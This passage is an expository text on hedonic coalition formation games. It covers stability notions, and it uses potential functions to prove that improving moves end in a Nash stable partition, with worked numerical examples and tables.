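### Which rule fits which group

Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, gives an example for each combination of free and restricted movement.

| Leaving | Joining | Example | Matching notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | an EU citizen moving to another EU country | Nash stability |
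| free | needs approval | a member of a club or research team moving to another | individual stability |
| needs approval | free | an army that takes any healthy volunteer | contractual Nash stability |
| needs approval | needs approval | a criminal organization whose members know its secrets | contractual individual stability |

Sung and Dimitrov also use criminal groups as an example, but to illustrate contractual Nash stability, arguing that joining a gang is easier than getting permission to leave it. The two papers differ on how gangs recruit, which determines which stability notion applies.

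Brandt and colleagues point out that the EU and NATO admit new members only by unanimous consent. A member can leave either one without the others' approval, so individual stability matches their rules most closely. Brandt and colleagues study majority votes because, they suggest, unanimity may be impractical or undesirable in smaller groups.

All these notions treat players as myopic, meaning they move whenever they gain immediately and ignore what others will do next. In the undesired guest game without vetoes, player 3 joins players 1 and 2, player 1 then leaves to be alone, and player 2 follows player 1, so player 3 is alone again. A player who foresaw this might not move. The members who vote or veto are also myopic, since they judge a newcomer only by its immediate effect on them.

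The model also has no side payments. Karakaya describes a hedonic game as one in which the division of each coalition's payoff is fixed in advance, so a newcomer can't offer the members a better share. In a milder version of the undesired guest, players 1 and 2 value each other at 2 and player 3 at −1, while player 3's values stay the same. Joining the pair would still give player 3 a gain of 3, and players 1 and 2 would lose only 1 each. If utility were money, player 3 could pay each of them 1.25 and all three would be better off. Without payments, players 1 and 2 veto the move.

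### When whole groups leave together

The notions so far cover moves by one player at a time, while the *core* covers moves by groups. A group *blocks* a partition if all its members strictly prefer forming a new coalition together to staying in their current coalitions. The players left behind have no say. A partition is in the core if no group blocks it.

Neither this test nor Nash stability implies the other. In the milder guest game, the grand coalition is Nash stable but not in the core. Players 1 and 2 each have utility 2 − 1 = 1 there, which is more than they would have alone, and player 3 is in its favorite coalition, so no player wants to leave alone. But players 1 and 2 would each have utility 2 if they left together.

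The partition {1,2},{3} is in the core, because players 1 and 2 are in their favorite coalition and will not join any blocking group. It is not Nash stable, because player 3 would gain by joining them. This game has exactly one Nash stable partition and exactly one core partition, and they are different.

The core is closer to individual stability, because in both cases the players whom a newcomer joins must agree. But a core partition can fail to be individually stable when a player is indifferent to a newcomer. Suppose player 2 wants to be with player 1, who doesn't care. If both are alone, player 2 can join player 1 without harming anyone, so the partition is not individually stable. It is still in the core, because player 1 would not be strictly better off in the pair. If no player is ever indifferent to a newcomer, every core partition is individually stable.

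The *strict core* closes this gap by letting a group block when at least one member gains and none loses. Every partition in the strict core is individually stable, but the strict core can be empty even when the core is not. In Sung and Dimitrov's example, player 1 wants to be with player 2 and would rather be alone than with player 3. Players 2 and 3 like the grand coalition best, are indifferent between their two possible partners, and like being alone least. The core contains {1,2},{3} and {1},{2,3}. Neither is in the strict core, because the player left alone would gain by pairing with player 2, who would be no worse off.

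A partition can be both Nash stable and core stable and still give two players a reason to act together. Karakaya gives an example with four players in the pairs {1,2},{3,4}. Player 2 would rather be with 4 and player 3 would rather be with 1, but players 2 and 3 don't want to be with each other. Neither gains by moving alone, which would create a group of three, and no blocking coalition exists, but both gain if they swap places, which gives {1,3},{2,4}. Players 1 and 4 then prefer to swap, which restores the original pairs. Karakaya calls a partition *strongly Nash stable* if no group can gain by such a coordinated move, and no partition in this game qualifies.

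## Why do improving moves stop when a potential function exists?

Suppose a partition is not Nash stable, and players keep making improving moves, one at a time, as long as anyone wants to move. In the three-player game where everyone likes pairs, this can go on forever. Starting from {1,3},{2}, player 1 leaves 3 for 2, player 2 then leaves 1 for 3, and player 3 leaves 2 for 1, which brings back {1,3},{2}. In the four-node network, the moves always end, whatever order the players move in.

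The reason is that the network has a *potential function* and the three-player game does not. A potential function gives each partition $\pi$ a number $\Phi(\pi)$ such that

$$\Phi(\pi') > \Phi(\pi) \quad \text{whenever an improving move leads from } \pi \text{ to } \pi'.$$

The same function must increase with every improving move, whichever player makes it. One player's utility usually doesn't, because it can fall when another player moves.

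### Why the moves end

By the inequality above, every improving move raises the potential. No partition can therefore recur in a sequence of improving moves, because its potential would have to be higher the second time, and a partition has only one potential.

The second premise is that the number of partitions is finite. There are $B_n$ partitions of $n$ players, so a sequence without repeats has at most $B_n - 1$ moves, which is 14 for four players. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the same kind of limit for finite games in general, based on the number of possible states.

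The third premise is that the players stop only when nobody has an improving move. The partition they stop in is then Nash stable by definition.

A game with a potential function therefore has a Nash stable partition. The players can reach one from any partition, such as the one in which everyone is alone, by making improving moves until they stop.

This argument holds for any order of moves, whether players take the best move available or just any improvement. Zech and Bullinger call convergence from a given starting partition *possible* if at least one sequence of moves reaches a stable partition, and *necessary* if every sequence does. A potential function makes convergence necessary from every starting partition.

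A game can have a stable partition without having a potential. Suppose the three players liked the grand coalition best and otherwise kept their rankings. The grand coalition would be Nash stable, and player 2 could reach it from {1,3},{2} in one move. But the players could also keep cycling through the three pairs as before, so convergence from {1,3},{2} would be possible but not guaranteed.

There is also a shorter proof that a stable partition exists. Because there are finitely many partitions, at least one has the highest potential. An improving move from that partition would raise the potential further, which is impossible, so no player has such a move. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* uses this argument. Because the argument does not follow any moves, it does not show that players who start elsewhere will reach a stable partition.

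### The potential of a symmetric game

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric additively separable game has a Nash stable partition. To prove this, we only need to find a potential function.

Write $w_{ij}$ for the value that players $i$ and $j$ give each other. Let the potential be the sum of these values over all pairs of players who share a coalition, counting each pair once:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_{\substack{\{i,j\}:\\ \pi(i) = \pi(j)}} w_{ij}.$$

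Now let player $i$ move from coalition $B$ to coalition $A$, which may be empty. Pairs that don't include $i$ stay together or apart as before, so they contribute the same amount to $\Phi$. The pairs that $i$ formed with its old companions drop out of the sum, and their values add up to $u_i(B)$. The pairs that $i$ forms with the members of $A$ enter the sum, and their values add up to $u_i(A \cup \{i\})$. Therefore

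$$\Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi) = u_i(A \cup \{i\}) - u_i(B).$$

The right-hand side is the mover's gain, which is positive for every improving move. Each such move therefore raises $\Phi$, so the termination argument applies.

Gairing and Savani use the players' total utility as the potential instead. Each pair's value counts twice in that total, once for each member, so total utility is $2\Phi$ and rises by twice the mover's gain. The other players' combined utility therefore rises by as much as the mover's. For example, when node 3 joins the triangle in the four-node network at $\gamma = 0.1$, it gains 0.7, and the other three nodes have a net gain of 0.7.

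Felipe and colleagues are inconsistent about this factor of two. They define a community's potential as half the sum of its members' utilities, but omit the half when they write the potential of a whole partition as a double sum. Their proof that the potential rises by the mover's gain uses the definition with the half, so the result holds. Counting each pair once avoids this inconsistency.

Without symmetry, an improving move can lower total utility. In the undesired guest game, player 3 gains by joining players 1 and 2, but total utility falls from 2 to 1.

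### Following the potential in the four-node network

In the network game, each pair of players in the same coalition adds $1-\gamma$ to the potential if they are linked and $-\gamma$ if they are not. The potential is therefore the number of links inside coalitions minus $\gamma$ times the number of pairs inside coalitions. The table follows a sequence given by Felipe and colleagues with $\gamma = 0.1$, which starts with nodes 0 and 3 together and the other two nodes alone.

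| Move | Resulting partition | Links inside | Pairs inside | Potential | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| start | {0,3},{1},{2} | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | |
| node 2 joins 0 and 3 | {0,2,3},{1} | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| node 1 joins the rest | {0,1,2,3} | 4 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Node 2 gains 0.8 because it is linked to node 0 but not to node 3. Node 1 then gains 0.9 from each of nodes 0 and 2 and loses 0.1 because it has no link to node 3.

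The same start also allows a longer route, in which node 2 joins node 1, node 0 leaves node 3 to join them, and node 3 then joins the other three. The gains are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which again add up to 2.5. The totals must match because each gain equals the rise in potential, and both routes raise the potential from 0.9 to 3.4.

The grand coalition is the only Nash stable partition of this network when $\gamma$ is below 1/3. So at $\gamma = 0.1$, every sequence of improving moves must end there, whichever of the 15 partitions it starts from.

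In other games, the moves can end in a partition that does not have the highest potential. Suppose there are four players, where 1 and 2 are worth 3 to each other, 3 and 4 are worth 3 to each other, and every other pair is worth −1. In the grand coalition each player has utility 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and would have 0 alone, so the grand coalition is Nash stable. Its potential is 6 − 4 = 2, while the partition {1,2},{3,4} has potential 6. To reach that partition by single moves, some player would first have to leave the grand coalition to be alone, which would lower that player's utility from 1 to 0.

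The potential argument also holds if some moves are unavailable, because $\Phi$ still rises with every improving move that remains. Gairing and Savani discuss *party affiliation games*, in which each player belongs to one of two parties and wants to maximize the sum of its values for the others in its party. Nobody can start a third party, but every switch that benefits the player who makes it still raises $\Phi$, so the switches end in a partition that is stable against switching, though some players might prefer to belong to no party. A rule that requires consent also only removes moves, so in a symmetric game the improving moves that remain must end too.

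### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games as a general class in 1996. In their setting, each player chooses a strategy and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A hedonic game with $n$ players fits this description if each player chooses one of $n$ numbered rooms and the players in the same room form a coalition. A player who shares a room can always find an empty one, because $n$ players can fill $n$ rooms only if each is alone. A choice of rooms is then a Nash equilibrium exactly when the resulting partition is Nash stable.

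Monderer and Shapley distinguished several kinds of potential by how closely each follows the mover's utility. When player $i$ moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, its utility changes by $\Delta u_i$ and the potential changes by $\Delta\Phi$. Each condition in the table must hold for every possible move, whether or not the player gains from it.

| Kind of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| exact | $\Delta u_i = \Delta\Phi$ |
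| weighted | $\Delta u_i = c_i\,\Delta\Phi$, with a fixed $c_i > 0$ for each player |
| ordinal | $\Delta u_i > 0$ exactly when $\Delta\Phi > 0$ |
| generalized ordinal | if $\Delta u_i > 0$, then $\Delta\Phi > 0$ |

Each kind of potential also satisfies the conditions below it in the table. For example, an exact potential is a weighted potential in which every $c_i$ is 1.

For example, in a game with two players, let $\Phi$ be 1 if the players are together and 0 if they are apart. If each player values the other at 1, $\Phi$ is an exact potential. If player 1 values player 2 at 3 and player 2 values player 1 at 1, $\Phi$ is a weighted potential with $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 1$.

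Now suppose player 1 wants company and player 2 is indifferent. An ordinal potential would have to be higher when they are together, because player 1 gains by joining player 2. It would also have to be the same whether they are together or apart, because player 2 can move between the two partitions without gaining or losing. These requirements contradict each other, so the game has no ordinal potential. But $\Phi$ is still a generalized ordinal potential, which has to rise only when a mover gains.

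An ordinal potential depends only on the players' rankings. If we replace every utility in a symmetric game with its cube, each player still ranks its coalitions in the same order, so $\Phi$ still rises exactly when a mover gains. But the sizes of the gains change, and they may no longer be proportional to the rise in potential.

An additively separable game has an exact potential if and only if it is symmetric. The derivation above shows that every symmetric game has one. Conversely, if a game has an exact potential, consider the partition in which everyone is alone. If player 1 joins player 2, the potential must rise by $v_1(2)$. If player 2 joins player 1 instead, it must rise by $v_2(1)$. Both moves produce the same partition, so $v_1(2) = v_2(1)$. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the game is symmetric.

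The termination argument needs only a generalized ordinal potential, but stricter kinds give more information about which partitions are stable. With an ordinal potential, a partition is Nash stable exactly when no single move raises the potential. This can fail for a generalized ordinal potential. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives an example in which every payoff is 0. Nobody can gain, so every outcome is an equilibrium and every function is a generalized ordinal potential. Most of these functions are higher at some equilibria than at others, so a single move can raise the potential even from an equilibrium.

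A potential can also assign each partition a list of numbers instead of a single number. We then compare two lists by the first entry in which they differ, as a dictionary orders words. A list cannot rank above itself, so the argument that no partition recurs still holds.

### Potentials exist exactly where moves cannot cycle

A finite game has a generalized ordinal potential exactly when no sequence of improving moves returns to its starting point. Voorneveld proves one direction by contradiction. If a game with a potential had such a returning sequence, the potential would rise at every step but end at its starting value. The three-player game at the start of this section therefore has no potential of any kind.

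For the other direction, suppose the improving moves of a finite game never cycle. Let $\ell(\pi)$ be the largest number of improving moves that the players can make in a row, starting from $\pi$. This number is finite because no partition recurs. If an improving move leads from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then the players can make that move first and follow it with the longest sequence from $\pi'$, so

$$\ell(\pi) \ge \ell(\pi') + 1.$$

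Every improving move therefore lowers $\ell$ by at least 1, and $-\ell$ is a potential.

For example, in one symmetric game, players 1 and 2 value each other at 1, players 1 and 3 at 5, and players 2 and 3 at −6. The table compares the potential $-\ell$ with the sum of the values of pairs in the same coalition.

| Partition | Improving moves lead to | $-\ell$ | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
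| {1,3},{2} | nowhere | 0 | 5 |
| {1,2},{3} | {1,3},{2} | −1 | 1 |
| {1},{2},{3} | {1,2},{3} or {1,3},{2} | −2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2},{3} or {1,3},{2} | −2 | 0 |
| {1},{2,3} | any of the other four | −3 | −6 |

Both columns of numbers rise with every improving move, but only the sum over pairs also gives the size of the mover's gain.

Constructing $-\ell$ requires knowing every sequence of moves, so it is rarely a practical way to prove that the sequences end. A formula such as the sum over pairs can prove this for a whole class of games at once. The equivalence is more useful for proving that a game has no potential, because a single cycle is enough. In Milchtaich and Winter's example, the five people return to their starting partition, so that game has no potential.

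### Why a bounded potential is not enough

Improving moves can go on forever even if a potential rises with every move and has an upper bound, as an example by Voorneveld shows. A single player chooses any positive number $x$ and receives $-1/x$. The player's utility is itself a potential, and it is always below 0. If the player starts at $x = 1$ and keeps doubling $x$, its utility goes from −1 to −1/2, then to −1/4 and −1/8, so the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The moves never end, although the gains never add up to more than 1. The game has no equilibrium, since a larger $x$ is always better.

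A bounded potential is enough if each move raises it by at least some fixed $\delta > 0$. If the potential always lies between $m$ and $M$, there can then be at most $(M-m)/\delta$ moves. In Voorneveld's example, a player who moves only for a gain of at least $\delta$ will stop by the time $x$ reaches $1/\delta$. The outcome is an approximate equilibrium, in which the player could still gain, but by less than $\delta$.

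With finitely many states, there are only finitely many possible moves, so the smallest rise in the potential from an improving move is positive. No separate condition on the gains is therefore needed.

Finiteness also guarantees that some state has the highest potential, which the shorter existence proof requires. Voorneveld constructs a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and the payoffs vary continuously with their choices. It has the ordinal potential

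$$P(x,y) = \frac{xy}{(x^2+y^2)^3},$$

with $P(0,0) = 0$. If both players choose $1/k$, the potential is $k^4/8$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases. Voorneveld proves that no other ordinal potential for this game has a maximum either. The game does have an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by moving alone when both choose 0, but one can't find it by maximizing a potential.

### Network games with an irrational γ

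Felipe and colleagues prove that improving moves in their network game end when $\gamma$ is a fraction $b/c$ of whole numbers. They leave the case of irrational $\gamma$ open, but the distinction between finiteness and a minimum gain settles it.

Their proof relies on a minimum gain. If a move gives a node $\Delta d$ more links and $\Delta n$ more companions, counting losses as negative, the node gains

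$$\Delta d - \gamma\,\Delta n.$$

When $\gamma = b/c$, the gain from a move is a whole number divided by $c$, so a positive gain is at least $1/c$. For instance, a node on its own might join seven others and have links to five of them. At $\gamma = 0.7$ it gains 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, the smallest positive gain possible for that $\gamma$.

If $\gamma$ is irrational, no such minimum holds for networks of every size. At $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.7071$, the same move gains about 0.05. A node that joins 41 others and is linked to 29 of them gains less than 0.009, and larger networks allow even smaller gains.

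But any network has finitely many partitions, and the potential rises with every improving move whether or not $\gamma$ is rational. No partition can recur, so the moves end for every real $\gamma$. Felipe and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that cycles are impossible and that a Bell number counts the partitions. They need a rational $\gamma$ only for their bound on the number of moves.

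### Why players must move one at a time

The potential rises by the mover's gain only if no other player moves at the same time. Felipe and colleagues exclude simultaneous moves from their model, and a two-node example shows that the result would fail if such moves were allowed.

Suppose there are two fixed groups, each containing one node, and the two nodes are linked. Each node would gain $1-\gamma$ by joining the other. If only one moves, they end up together and neither can gain by moving again. If both switch groups at once, they are still apart and each would still gain by joining the other, so they can keep switching forever. Each move would bring a gain if the other node stayed put, but because both move, the potential stays at 0.

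We can calculate the error in general. Let player $i$ in coalition $A$ and player $j$ in coalition $B$ swap places in a symmetric game, and let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gains that each would have made by moving alone. Each of these gains includes the value $w_{ij}$ of joining the other player, but after the swap the two are still apart. The potential therefore changes by

$$\Delta\Phi = g_i + g_j - 2w_{ij}.$$

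If two nodes are linked only to each other, $g_i = g_j = w_{ij}$, so swapping them leaves the potential unchanged. If $w_{ij}$ is larger than the average of $g_i$ and $g_j$, the swap lowers the potential.

Dislike can cause the same problem. Suppose two players who value each other at −1 are in one group and the other group is empty. Each would gain 1 if only that player left. If both move to the empty group at once, they are still together and no better off.

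Simultaneous improving moves still raise the potential when they don't interfere with each other. If two players leave different coalitions and join two others, so that four coalitions are involved, neither move changes the other player's gain, and the potential rises by the sum of the two gains.

Randomizing who moves can also break the deadlock. Suppose that in each round, every player who wants to move does so with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Whenever the two linked nodes are apart, they have an even chance of ending up together in the next round, so it takes them two rounds on average. In any finite game with a potential, there is always some chance that players will move one at a time until they reach a stable partition. They will therefore reach one eventually with probability 1, even though the potential may fall along the way.

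Felipe and colleagues describe the phase of their method in which nodes move individually as "inherently distributed" and well suited to decentralized systems. Each node can work out its own gain from local information, but the convergence proof no longer applies if many nodes move at the same time. A decentralized version therefore needs some way to prevent conflicting moves from happening simultaneously.

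The argument does not cover groups that leave together either. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 3 to each other, players 1 and 3 are worth 2 to each other, as are players 2 and 4, and all other pairs are worth 0. In the partition {1,3},{2,4}, players 1 and 2 each gain 1 if they leave to form a pair, but the potential falls from 4 to 3 because the players they leave behind lose 2 each. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* credits Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez with the proof that a symmetric game can have an empty core, meaning that in every partition some group would gain by leaving together.

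## Which hedonic games have a potential for free moves?

If players can move without anyone's consent, improving moves in a symmetric game always end in a Nash stable partition. But exact symmetry is a demanding condition, because two people may like each other even though the friendship matters far more to one of them.

### Players who feel more or less strongly

Suppose each pair of players has a common weight $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, and each player multiplies its weights by its own positive factor $c_i$:

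$$v_i(j) = c_i\,w_{ij}.$$

All of player $i$'s utilities are then $c_i$ times what they would be in the symmetric game with weights $w_{ij}$. The player ranks its coalitions in the same order in both games, so the two games have the same improving moves and the same Nash stable partitions. Let $\Phi$ again be the sum of $w_{ij}$ over all pairs who share a coalition. When player $i$ moves from $B$ to $A$,

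$$u_i(A \cup \{i\}) - u_i(B) = c_i\,\bigl(\Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi)\bigr).$$

This makes $\Phi$ a weighted potential, so every sequence of improving moves ends.

Total utility no longer works as a potential. Let $w_{12} = 1$, $w_{13} = 2$ and $w_{23} = -2$, and let player 2 have the factor 10 while the others have the factor 1. In the partition {1,2},{3}, player 1 has utility 1 and player 2 has utility 10. Player 1 gains 1 by joining player 3. This move raises $\Phi$ from 1 to 2 but lowers total utility from 11 to 4. The players then stay where they are, because player 2 would get $10 \times (1-2) = -10$ by joining them.

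No other additively separable game has a weighted potential. The earlier argument for exact potentials, in which either of two lone players joins the other, now gives $v_1(2)/c_1 = v_2(1)/c_2$. We can take this common value as $w_{12}$.

This gives a quick test for a game in which we know only the values $v_i(j)$. Two players must like each other, dislike each other or both be indifferent. Any three players must also satisfy

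$$v_1(2)\,v_2(3)\,v_3(1) = v_2(1)\,v_3(2)\,v_1(3),$$

because both sides equal $c_1c_2c_3\,w_{12}w_{23}w_{13}$. The undesired guest game fails the test because player 3 likes two players who dislike player 3.

### Values for groups as well as pairs

Some groups are worth more or less than you would expect from their pairs of members. Warut Suksompong's *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* gives the example of a police department with several subdivisions. The chief forms teams from officers in the same subdivision, and how well a team works depends on its whole membership.

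In a *subset-neutral game*, every nonempty set $S$ of players has one value $w(S)$, which is the same for all its members. A player's utility is the sum of these values over all the subsets of its coalition that contain it:

$$u_i(C) = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq C\\ i \in S}} w(S).$$

If only pairs have nonzero values, this is a symmetric additively separable game. It is essential that all members of a set share its value. Suksompong shows that if each player could have its own value for each set, the formula could represent every hedonic game. We would start with the player's utility from being alone and then, for each larger coalition, choose the value of the full set to make up the remaining difference.

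The potential is the sum of the values of all sets whose members are together:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_{C \in \pi}\;\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq C} w(S).$$

As with pairs, only the sets that contain player $i$ matter when $i$ moves from $B$ to $A$. Those inside $B$ contribute a total of $u_i(B)$ before the move, and those inside $A \cup \{i\}$ contribute a total of $u_i(A \cup \{i\})$ after it, so the potential changes by exactly the mover's gain.

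Suksompong uses this calculation only to prove that a Nash stable partition exists, but it covers every possible move, so it also proves convergence from every starting partition.

In one three-player game, $w(\{1,2\}) = 3$, $w(\{1,3\}) = 2$, $w(\{2,3\}) = 1$ and $w(\{1,2,3\}) = -6$. A player alone has value 0. In the grand coalition, player 1 gets $3 + 2 - 6 = -1$.

| Partition | Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Potential |
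|---|---|---:|
| {1},{2},{3} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | −1, −2, −3 | 0 |
| {1},{2,3} | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| {1,3},{2} | 2, 0, 2 | 2 |
| {1,2},{3} | 3, 3, 0 | 3 |

Each player wants to be with either of the others but not both, so the game is not additively separable. Improving moves can end only in {1,2},{3}. For example, if player 2 leaves the grand coalition, it gains 2 and the potential rises from 0 to 2. Player 1 then leaves player 3 for player 2, gaining 1, and the potential rises to 3.

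These preferences match those in Aziz and Savani's three-player game, in which moves can cycle forever, except that player 2 now prefers player 1 to player 3. The original preferences would require $w(\{1,2\}) > w(\{1,3\})$ for player 1, $w(\{1,3\}) > w(\{2,3\})$ for player 3, and $w(\{2,3\}) > w(\{1,2\})$ for player 2. These three inequalities cannot all hold.

### Utility as a marginal contribution

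We can describe subset-neutral games more simply. Let $V(C)$ be the sum of $w(S)$ over all nonempty subsets of $C$, with $V(\emptyset) = 0$. Taking player $i$ out of $C$ removes exactly the sets that contain $i$, so

$$u_i(C) = V(C) - V(C \setminus \{i\}).$$

A player's utility is its *marginal contribution*, the amount it adds to the value of its coalition. The potential is the total value $\sum_{C \in \pi} V(C)$.

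The converse also holds. Given any function $V$ with $V(\emptyset) = 0$, we can find the values $w(S)$ by working from small sets to large ones, using

$$w(S) = V(S) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq S} w(T).$$

These are the only hedonic games with an exact potential. To see this, we can shift each player's utility so that being alone counts as 0, which does not affect any gains. Let $V(C)$ be the potential of the partition in which the members of $C$ are together and everyone else is alone, minus the potential of the partition in which everyone is alone. If player $i$ leaves $C$ to be alone, its utility falls by $u_i(C)$ and the potential falls by $V(C) - V(C \setminus \{i\})$. With an exact potential, these amounts are equal.

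It follows that a hedonic game has an exact potential exactly when

$$u_i(C) - u_i(C \setminus \{j\}) = u_j(C) - u_j(C \setminus \{i\})$$

for every coalition $C$ and any two members $i$ and $j$. In words, player $j$'s presence must add as much to player $i$'s utility as player $i$'s presence adds to player $j$'s, whoever else is there. The condition is necessary because both sides equal $V(C) - V(C \setminus \{i\}) - V(C \setminus \{j\}) + V(C \setminus \{i,j\})$. It is also sufficient. We can define $V(C)$ by adding the members one at a time and summing the utility that each has on arrival, and the condition ensures that the order of arrival does not affect the total. In an additively separable game, the condition reduces to $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$.

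An anonymous game has a potential for free moves if all players assign the same utility $f(k)$ to a coalition of size $k$. Suksompong's example is a teacher who gives groups of different sizes different amounts of work. We can take $V(C) = f(1) + f(2) + \dots + f(|C|)$, because removing one member removes the last term, which is that member's utility in $C$.

Suppose there are four students, and $f(1), \dots, f(4)$ are 0, 2, 3 and 1. Coalitions of sizes 1 to 4 then have values 0, 2, 5 and 6. If the students start in two pairs, one of them gains 1 by joining the other pair, and the student left alone then gains 1 by joining the other three. The potential rises from 4 to 5 and then to 6, while total utility goes from 8 to 9 and then down to 4. Moves that increase $V$ at every step can therefore leave the players worse off as a group.

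This argument works only if the students agree about sizes. The two-player game in which only one player wants company is also anonymous, but it has no Nash stable partition.

### Sharing a profit

Marginal contributions also arise when companies pay workers for what they add. Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, study workers who choose among a fixed number of companies. In their *fair-value game*, a worker's pay is the company's profit minus what the profit would be without that worker. Total profit is then an exact potential, because a move changes it by exactly the change in the mover's pay. This holds even if the companies have different profit functions, in which case workers care which company they join as well as who their coworkers are. If the profit functions are the same, workers care only about their coworkers, as in a hedonic game.

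This payment rule can cost more than the company earns. If two people produce nothing alone and 10 together, each has a marginal contribution of 10, so their pay adds up to 20. Augustine and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the profit function is *submodular*, meaning that a worker adds at least as much profit to a small group as to a larger group that contains it. If the workers join one by one, each adds at least as much profit on arrival as they would by joining last, which is the amount they are paid, so total pay is no more than total profit.

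A company can also pay each worker its *Shapley value*, which is its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the workers could have joined. This pays out the whole profit. Augustine and colleagues prove that the resulting game has an exact potential too, in which a company with workers $C$ contributes

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq Q \subseteq C} \frac{(|Q|-1)!\,(|C|-|Q|)!}{|C|!}\,v(Q),$$

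where $v(Q)$ is the profit that the workers in $Q$ would make. A worker's Shapley value is its marginal contribution to this sum. The table shows the two payment rules for identical workers whose company earns 10, 16 or 18.

| Workers | Profit | Pay by marginal contribution | Pay by Shapley value | Company's share of the Shapley potential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 each | 10 each | 10 |
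| 2 | 16 | 6 each | 8 each | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 each | 6 each | 24 |

Suppose all three workers are at one company and one worker moves to an empty company. Under pay by marginal contribution, the mover gains 8, and total profit rises from 18 to 26. Under Shapley pay, the mover gains 4, and the potential rises from 24 to 28.

A game can have a potential even when players have unequal bargaining power. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) credits Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell with showing that weighted Shapley values, which favor some players over others, give a weighted potential. The paper extends this result to a more general class of weights, for which the potential is a list of numbers.

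An equal split does not guarantee a Nash stable partition. All members of a coalition would receive the same amount, so the players would agree on a ranking of coalitions. Suksompong gives a three-player game with such a ranking and no Nash stable partition.

Anyone who can choose the payment rule can choose one that gives the game a potential. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) does this for participants who form clusters to train machine-learning models. It makes the payments symmetric between each pair of participants, so the game has an exact potential.

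### When everyone agrees who is desirable

Burani and Zwicker (2003), in *Coalition formation games with separable preferences*, take a different approach and look for partitions that are both Nash stable and in the core. They begin with symmetric games whose values break down into contributions by individual players. In the simplest case, each player has a weight $w(i)$, which may be negative, and

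$$v_i(j) = v_j(i) = w(i) + w(j).$$

They then replace the numbers with six conditions on rankings, and call preferences that meet these conditions *descending separable*. Karakaya restates the conditions, which assume a fixed order of the players from highest to lowest. Ignoring ties, they are as follows.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| common ranking of individuals | everyone prefers a higher-ranked player as a sole companion |
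| descending desire | if a player would rather join a group than be alone, so would any higher-ranked player outside the group |
| separable preferences | a newcomer improves a player's coalition exactly when the player would rather pair with the newcomer than be alone |
| group separable preferences | if a player would rather be with a group than alone, adding the group improves the player's coalition |
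| responsive preferences | replacing a companion with one the player prefers as a partner improves the coalition |
| replaceable preferences | if a member would rather be in a coalition than alone, so would every higher-ranked member |

One can find the stable partition by going through the players from highest-ranked to lowest. Each player joins the growing coalition unless it strictly prefers to be alone. Once a player refuses, the coalition is complete, and that player and everyone ranked below it stay alone. Burani and Zwicker prove that the resulting partition is Nash stable and in the core. Karakaya later proved that it is also strongly Nash stable, so no group can gain by a coordinated move.

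This construction proves that a stable partition exists. If there are no ties, each player who joins makes an improving move, so the construction also shows that players who start alone can reach the stable partition. It does not show that they will reach it whatever order they move in, or that sequences of moves from other partitions end.

With individual weights the game is symmetric, so every sequence of improving moves ends, though perhaps not in the partition that Burani and Zwicker construct. Let four players have weights 6, 2, −2 and −3. Player 2 gains $6 + 2 = 8$ by joining player 1, and player 3 then gains $4 + 0 = 4$ by joining both. Player 4 would get $3 - 1 - 5 = -3$ by joining all three, so it stays alone, and the final partition is {1,2,3},{4}.

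If player 4 moves before player 3, it gains 2 by joining players 1 and 2. Player 3 would then get $4 + 0 - 5 = -1$ by joining them, so the moves end at {1,2,4},{3}. This partition is Nash stable but not in the core, because forming {1,2,3} would raise the utilities of players 1, 2 and 3 from 11, 7 and 0 to 12, 8 and 4.

Preferences are top responsive when each player judges a coalition first by the best group they could form from its members. *Top responsiveness and stable partitions in coalition formation games* (2005) proves that a Nash stable partition exists if such preferences also satisfy a mutuality condition.

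### Stable partitions without a potential

Some games have a Nash stable partition for a simpler reason. A player can leave the grand coalition only by going off alone, so the grand coalition is Nash stable whenever nobody would rather be alone. This is always true in an additively separable game without negative values. If no value is positive, the singleton partition is Nash stable, because nobody gains by joining another player.

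Neither argument requires symmetry or guarantees convergence. Suppose player 1 values player 2 at 1, player 2 values player 3 at 1, player 3 values player 1 at 1, and all other values are 0. From {1,2},{3}, player 2 leaves to join 3, player 3 leaves to join 1, and player 1 leaves to join 2, which restores the original partition. Each move gains 1. If player 3 had joined the other two at the start, the moves would have ended there, because the grand coalition gives all three players utility 1.

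Moves can also cycle when all values are negative. Suppose player 1 values player 2 at −2 and player 3 at −1, player 2 values player 3 at −2 and player 1 at −1, and player 3 values player 1 at −2 and player 2 at −1. Starting from {1,2},{3}, player 1 leaves to join player 3, player 3 then leaves to join player 2, and player 2 leaves to join player 1, which restores the starting partition. Each move raises the mover's utility from −2 to −1, but being alone would raise it to 0. If every mover chose to be alone, no player would move twice, so the moves would end.

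### Averages instead of sums

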